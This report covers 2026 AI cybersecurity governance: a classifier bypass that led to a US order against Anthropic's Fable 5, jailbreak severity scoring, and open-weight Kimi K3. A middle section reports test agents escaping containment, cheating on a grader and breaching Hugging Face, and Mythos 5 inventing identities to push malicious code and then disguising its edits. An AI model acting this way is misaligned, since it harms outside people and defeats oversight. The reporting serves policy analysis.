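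The government said much less in public. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation. He found it "difficult to fathom" how the company could then call a bypass of its protections not serious, according to New Kerala (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, took questions from a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quoted him saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

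When committee members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought better of the safeguards than the order implied. But Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, did not say when CAISI reached this view.

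Amazon has not publicly said how serious it thought the bypass was. Its spokesperson said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share details of such discussions. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had been worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the shutdown hurt the company.

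Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the letter's claim that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

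That last claim goes too far. Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at it than any other model. But the signatories also said that other models could reproduce the reported results. This agrees with Anthropic's tests, and anyone with the Amazon report can easily check it. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on what the researchers had shown. Officials seem to have feared that someone could extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. The evidence doesn't rule that out, but Sacks and Kessler gave no example of such a task.

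The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but could not establish the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

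Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned whether hostility towards the company had contributed to the order. Sacks denied that the two were connected. If officials had already lost trust in Anthropic, showing that one bypass was harmless would not have been enough to change their minds.

### How a classifier decides what to block

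Part of the disagreement comes from the way Anthropic set up Fable 5's classifiers. Some security requests are clearly benign, some are clearly harmful, and many in between could come from either a defender or an attacker. Anthropic later published a fuller description, which splits the ambiguous requests in two:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow |
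| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large share |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |

Searching for vulnerabilities appears in the low-risk row only when other widely available models could find the same flaws. If only Fable 5 could find them, Anthropic counts the search as high-risk. More searches therefore count as low-risk as other companies' models improve.

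A classifier can't know a user's intent, and it makes mistakes, so Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless and lets through only those that look very clearly safe. The company calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In its launch post, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Security workers still complained on launch day that Fable 5 refused basic defensive tasks.

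The safety margin also affects what a jailbreak achieves. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to requests inside the margin, which Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable answering anyway. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks get answers to dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Anthropic considers the Amazon bypass minor, but even a minor bypass can look like a serious failure to an outsider, because the model has done something its safeguards were supposed to prevent. A wide safety margin may even lead to more such reports, since it blocks more behaviour that is harmless and that researchers can then unlock.

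To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure is for this technique only, not for malicious requests in general. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. To use invented figures, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The classifier blocks 990 malicious requests and misses 10, but it also blocks 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless requests. About 98% of the 50,940 blocked requests therefore come from legitimate users.

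The developer could loosen the classifier until it flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 95% of malicious ones. It would then block 9,990 harmless requests, a fifth as many as before, and miss 50 malicious ones, five times as many. Which setting is better depends on how much damage one missed request can do. For a model that can write new exploits, stopping 40 more malicious requests might justify about 40,000 more false alarms. It probably wouldn't for a model whose help attackers could easily get elsewhere.

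Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer has reason to investigate an account that keeps triggering the classifier. Anthropic stores Fable 5 usage data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and respond to them.

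Developers can adjust these settings after release. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported complaints in July that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and refused basic biology questions. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, flags fewer security requests than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A first check runs on every request, and only the requests it flags go to a second. The first check can therefore flag requests fairly readily, because the second can clear those flagged by mistake.

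### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

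The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores together:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score goes to output that would significantly speed up an expert.
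- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score.

A jailbreak that adds no capability stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw.

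Under this rule, the Amazon bypass would probably have rated CJS-0 or close to it, because older and weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic wrote the first draft while defending itself against the claim that the bypass was serious, so the scale unsurprisingly supports its position. The rule is still reasonable, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does them little good. Amazon, which reported the bypass, is also helping to revise the draft.

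Adding up scores can underrate some dangers, such as a technique that works only once but could reveal a severe flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft therefore lets assessors raise the final rating, but never lower it. Capability gain is also difficult to measure, because assessors have to know what every other available model can do, and that changes every few months.

The scale doesn't include a threshold for government intervention. Anthropic has said only that it would start deploying preliminary countermeasures itself as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It has also opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praised the programme for letting researchers publish their findings and warn other developers, but noted that it is unpaid and covers only cybersecurity.

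### The terms that ended the order

Senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick's letter lifting the order listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

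Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company promised designated government bodies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its misuse reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for joint research. It also agreed to help develop a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

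Much of this extended Anthropic's nearly two years of work with government testers. The new classifier was the only change that directly addressed the reported bypass. Early access is probably more useful to the government in the long run, because testers can find problems before customers depend on a model. But when Anthropic made these promises, the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market and the company was preparing to go public, so the promises were voluntary only in a limited sense.

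### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar intervention before the Anthropic dispute was over. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

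OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners would get access and that the government would approve each customer separately. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, in practice, OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

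OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, and placed it below the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found possible starting points for an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government wanted limits anyway, so it was either using a lower threshold than OpenAI or waiting for its own results.

OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two-week delay made the model safer.

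The request did much less damage than the order against Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had yet built anything on GPT-5.6, whereas businesses using Fable 5 had to find and replace it in their own software overnight. Early intervention also gives a developer time to fix problems without customers waiting. But refusing would have been risky for OpenAI, which had just watched the government shut down a competitor's model.

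### Acting without a statute or a threshold

The law behind the Fable 5 order was not written for AI models that people use over the internet. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The article calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

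The rule Lutnick cited was narrower than his order. It covers military intelligence users from a set group of countries that includes China and Russia, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that using a model counts as exporting it. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

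The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on many of its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. The essay counters that the rules don't treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

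The advantage of acting this way was speed. The letter came barely a day after Jassy's call. Kessler told the House committee that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. If the bypass had given attackers a working universal jailbreak, a month of consultation would have been far too long.

But the government could act quickly partly because it didn't have to explain itself. Anthropic had to use another company's report to work out what to fix. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that no developer can meet that standard and that enforcing it might rule out useful frontier models. In the eventual settlement, the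 government accepted a classifier that still misses the technique in a small fraction of cases.

The order could also make companies less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with the government about their models. Amazon's researchers did what security researchers are supposed to do, and their report led to the shutdown of a product Amazon had invested in. A clear rule about which findings lead to which response would make reporting less risky.

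In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process. Warner also wanted Congress to pass a law for testing and approving frontier models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told the same hearing that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

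The administration's framework comes from an executive order of 2 June, which directed agencies to set up voluntary testing before release. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the framework. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) described the result as a licensing regime that the government officially denies having. This mandate is odd because an authority can punish a developer severely even though no law specifies which safeguards the developer must have.

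The threshold was just as unclear. An official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release, and that no other model on the market had reached that level. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, roughly as capable as the early version of Mythos Preview. Whether GPT-5.5 met the threshold depends on which version of Mythos the official meant and which tests the government used. A developer needs to know both to tell whether it must ask permission to release a new model.

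## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

The dispute over Fable 5 was about what a malicious user might get a model to do. A few weeks later, in July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked real organisations and people outside the tests, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI ran one test and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other. Politicians and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic soon cited the attacks as reasons for new rules.

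### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The system accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

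OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. It made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and ran them without the classifiers that protect its products. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

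OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributed the breach mainly to the research model. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI platform, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

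The test contributed to the incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents tried increasingly risky approaches instead of giving up. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. It did not, so they gained nothing by continuing. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong and refused to take part.

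OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running such monitoring on these tests. It now requires this monitoring for tests of its most capable models.

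### The British government's test

The unsanctioned behaviour in AISI's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of simulated hacking challenges using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent messages and harmful files to real people. AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that several attempts came close and that vigilant people had stopped them. It halted all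 the runs within an hour of the first alert. It has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not have to escape. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a setup mistake made the challenge appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions, but AISI was surprised by how far the agents went. Some misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge legitimately. AISI does not know whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

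Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

### Why safeguards against misuse did not help

Account bans and identity checks target users who shouldn't have access, but the users here were a model's own developer and a government testing body, both with good reasons to run the tests. Refusal training and classifiers can stop a model from hacking, but testers have to weaken them to measure its full ability. In the OpenAI case, the models had instructions to hack but none to go outside the test environment, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster.

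Tests like these need protections that don't depend on anyone's intentions, such as better isolation, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working. Some protections built for products would also have helped. OpenAI found that its research model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This suggests that the tests are a poor guide to the risk from ordinary use, though the figure is OpenAI's own and even a very low rate could matter across millions of sessions.

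AISI said that nobody could buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The difference between testing and real use may be smaller for Mythos 5, because its vetted users get it with fewer safeguards than Fable 5 has.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown.

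The bill covers companies that offer other people access to an AI system, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a new model until the year after its release, since it would have no earlier revenue, though DHS could change the definitions by rule. The bill also exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

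A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. DHS would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The agency would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities.

DHS could issue an emergency order once it had determined, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these incidents had occurred outside a test:

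- A model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- A model hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

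Companies would have to report any such incident within 15 days of learning about it. DHS's orders would have to be proportionate. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

The sponsors of the kill switch bill said in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), that it "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 dispute. The bill probably would not have applied to either, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) pointed out that the breach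 began inside a test, with an unreleased model. The test arguably stopped being "structured" once the agents reached another company, but the bill still wouldn't cover the unreleased model. The Fable 5 bypass also came from researchers testing a model, and nobody reported that the model had acted on its own.

One reason for the mismatch is that the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before either company had announced the breach. The news gave the sponsors an occasion to introduce a bill they had already written. A shutdown power would not have solved OpenAI's main problem, because the company could already stop its agents and did so after it noticed what they were doing. The bill's reporting duty might have more effect than the kill switch if it covered tests, because companies would then have a reason to look harder for such incidents.

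AI safety groups praised the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, but it was still in committee in late November.

### Inquiries in Europe and California

The European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It was interested in Anthropic because of a third case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the EU's AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting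 summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

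The Commission can now fine companies under the AI Act, but the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers these tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU's AI rules may apply to a model's release but not to the tests beforehand, even when those tests harm other companies.

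In the United States, state officials moved sooner than Congress. A group of fifteen states led by Iowa's attorney general demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His complaint relies on laws that aren't specific to AI. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and asks the court for civil penalties and changes to the company's practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

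According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", rather than a case of AI simply going rogue, because OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI supports part of this claim by admitting that it missed early signs and ran the tests without its usual monitoring. Whether that amounts to a public nuisance is for the court to decide.

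*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that California also alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The press accounts don't explain what counts as an escape. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, which could be true even if the state's figure is right. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

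### The change of mood in Congress

By September, members of both parties were proposing AI safety laws. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* linked the proposals to fears that developers were losing control of their models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned to investigate the Hugging Face breach and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". OpenAI was itself lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements.

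The incidents contributed to a bipartisan bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating, but people close to the talks told Semafor that the main motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Members of Congress have since introduced several broader bills on frontier models, but none has passed.

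### Rules on misuse or rules on testing

The July events are strong evidence for rules on testing. Two capable organisations lost control of what their agents were doing, and outsiders bore some of the consequences. Rules could require better containment, live monitoring and quick warnings to anyone affected.

These tests support rules on misuse only indirectly. OpenAI's models broke into a real company without seeing its source code, so a criminal with a similar model and no working safeguards could do the same on purpose. That is a good reason to take misuse seriously, but the tests can't show whether product safeguards are too weak, because the testers had turned many of them off.

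Several people nevertheless drew conclusions that the incidents don't fully support. Lieu's press release said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone rogue, although OpenAI later attributed the breach mainly to the unreleased model. The press release also warned that AI systems can "resist human intervention", but neither OpenAI's account nor AISI's describes an agent resisting an attempt to switch it off. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the breach "proves a point we've long believed", that AI safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Open models did help his company investigate the intrusion, but a closed model might have done as well. OpenAI encouraged defenders to apply for access to its own models.

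Lawmakers would have to write testing rules carefully, because pre-release testing is itself a safeguard. A law that only demanded more tests of hacking ability would give agents more chances to escape the test environment. Very tight containment could make the tests less realistic, which is why AISI had allowed internet access. Rules that bind only AI companies would not have covered the British incident, because the government was running that test.

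## Kimi K3 and models anyone can download

Anthropic could ban spies, retrain a classifier and take Fable 5 offline because its models run on computers it controls. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed that it had been broken into, and published the weights on 27 July.

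### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. For the first eleven days, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's own apps and its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within days of the launch, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions.

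The weights are a 1.56-terabyte download. The main restriction in the licence, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies to businesses that sell access to AI models and, with their affiliates, take in more than $20 million over twelve months. They must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. On the day of the release, seven hosting companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's prices. The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* that Moonshot also published tools for running AI agents at scale.

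Few people can run a model this big at home. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. Most users, including most criminals, would have to pay a host, rent the chips or use somebody else's without permission. One group in Google's November report ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into.

### The joint assessment of 23 July

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing bodies, examined K3 before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first was ExploitBench, the set of 41 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine that Epoch AI also used in its index. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model until then. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, which the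 leading closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. K3's average was close to the 16 steps completed by Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

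The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them. This understates how useful K3 was to criminals, who would have faced refusals and classifiers on the American services, whereas K3 attempted the attacks without modification.

K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain. UK AISI and CAISI calculated it from ExploitBench alone because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. The score has a wider confidence interval than those of other models, which were tested on more tasks of more kinds, and K3 might be better or worse at skills that ExploitBench doesn't cover. A second outside test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found K3 much more reliable over long sessions than GLM-5.2. K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of where it was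 in an attack, but its vulnerability research did not reach a confirmed result.

### Where the developer's control ends

K3 is like any other open-weight model in that its developer, Moonshot, can't monitor it on other people's machines or recall the copies. Moonshot also can't repair a safeguard for everyone at once, which Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. Moonshot could publish a safer version of K3, but attackers could keep using the old one.

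Users can also remove refusal training, though recent Chinese models may have little of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and that testers easily got past those refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with access to GLM-5.3 can repeat the test.

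Some of the problem has nothing to do with open weights. The joint assessment was done while K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service, where the company could have run classifiers or refused hacking requests. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also refused nothing in British tests in December. The testers used Moonshot's API, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). A rule on safeguards for hosted models could have covered both cases if it had applied to a company in Beijing.

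### What can still be done

**Testing before release** gives everyone a warning. The joint assessment appeared four days before Moonshot released K3's weights on schedule. The release was defensible because K3 was well behind models already on sale. But a test of the model as released can underestimate what people will later get it to do. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and it was performing about as well as Claude Mythos 5 within months of the K3 assessment. Few attackers have Moonshot's computing power, though some governments do. Testers who want to know the worst case would themselves have to train the model further for hacking.

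Staged release gives defenders a head start. In August, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners and launched a service that used the model to scan code for flaws, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By late September, Fasano and colleagues were describing a general release without meaningful safeguards, so the partners' head start was at most about six weeks. Moonshot planned a gap of up to eleven days between announcing K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. Eleven days is long enough to run some tests, but not to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit.

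**Data filtering** removes some of a model's hacking ability. K3.1 Pro's hacking ability kept rising during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding material. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports a test of the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the filtering exploited 90.5% of the flaws within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the filtered version.

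Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model still succeeded four times out of five and was better at this than K3. The figures come from Moonshot's internal test and don't show how easily someone could restore the lost ability with more training, although resistance to retraining is the main advantage Bengio and colleagues claim for filtering.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to push the limits of what any model can do in hacking. Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A stated rule is good to have, but this one depends on what competitors sell. If American companies release more dangerous models, Moonshot can publish more dangerous weights three months later and still follow its rule.

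**Limits on hosting services** work more like the safeguards on closed models. A host sees its customers' requests, so it can run classifiers, look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. K3's size makes these limits more effective, because most people who want to use it need a host. Moonshot's licence already requires large hosts to sign an agreement. The clause Willison quotes is about revenue, but a developer could use a similar one to require monitoring.

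A determined attacker would look for a host that doesn't check, perhaps in another country, or use a smaller model that needs fewer chips. Hosting rules would mostly catch careless or less skilled attackers unless many countries adopted them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as governing open-source AI.

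### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates.

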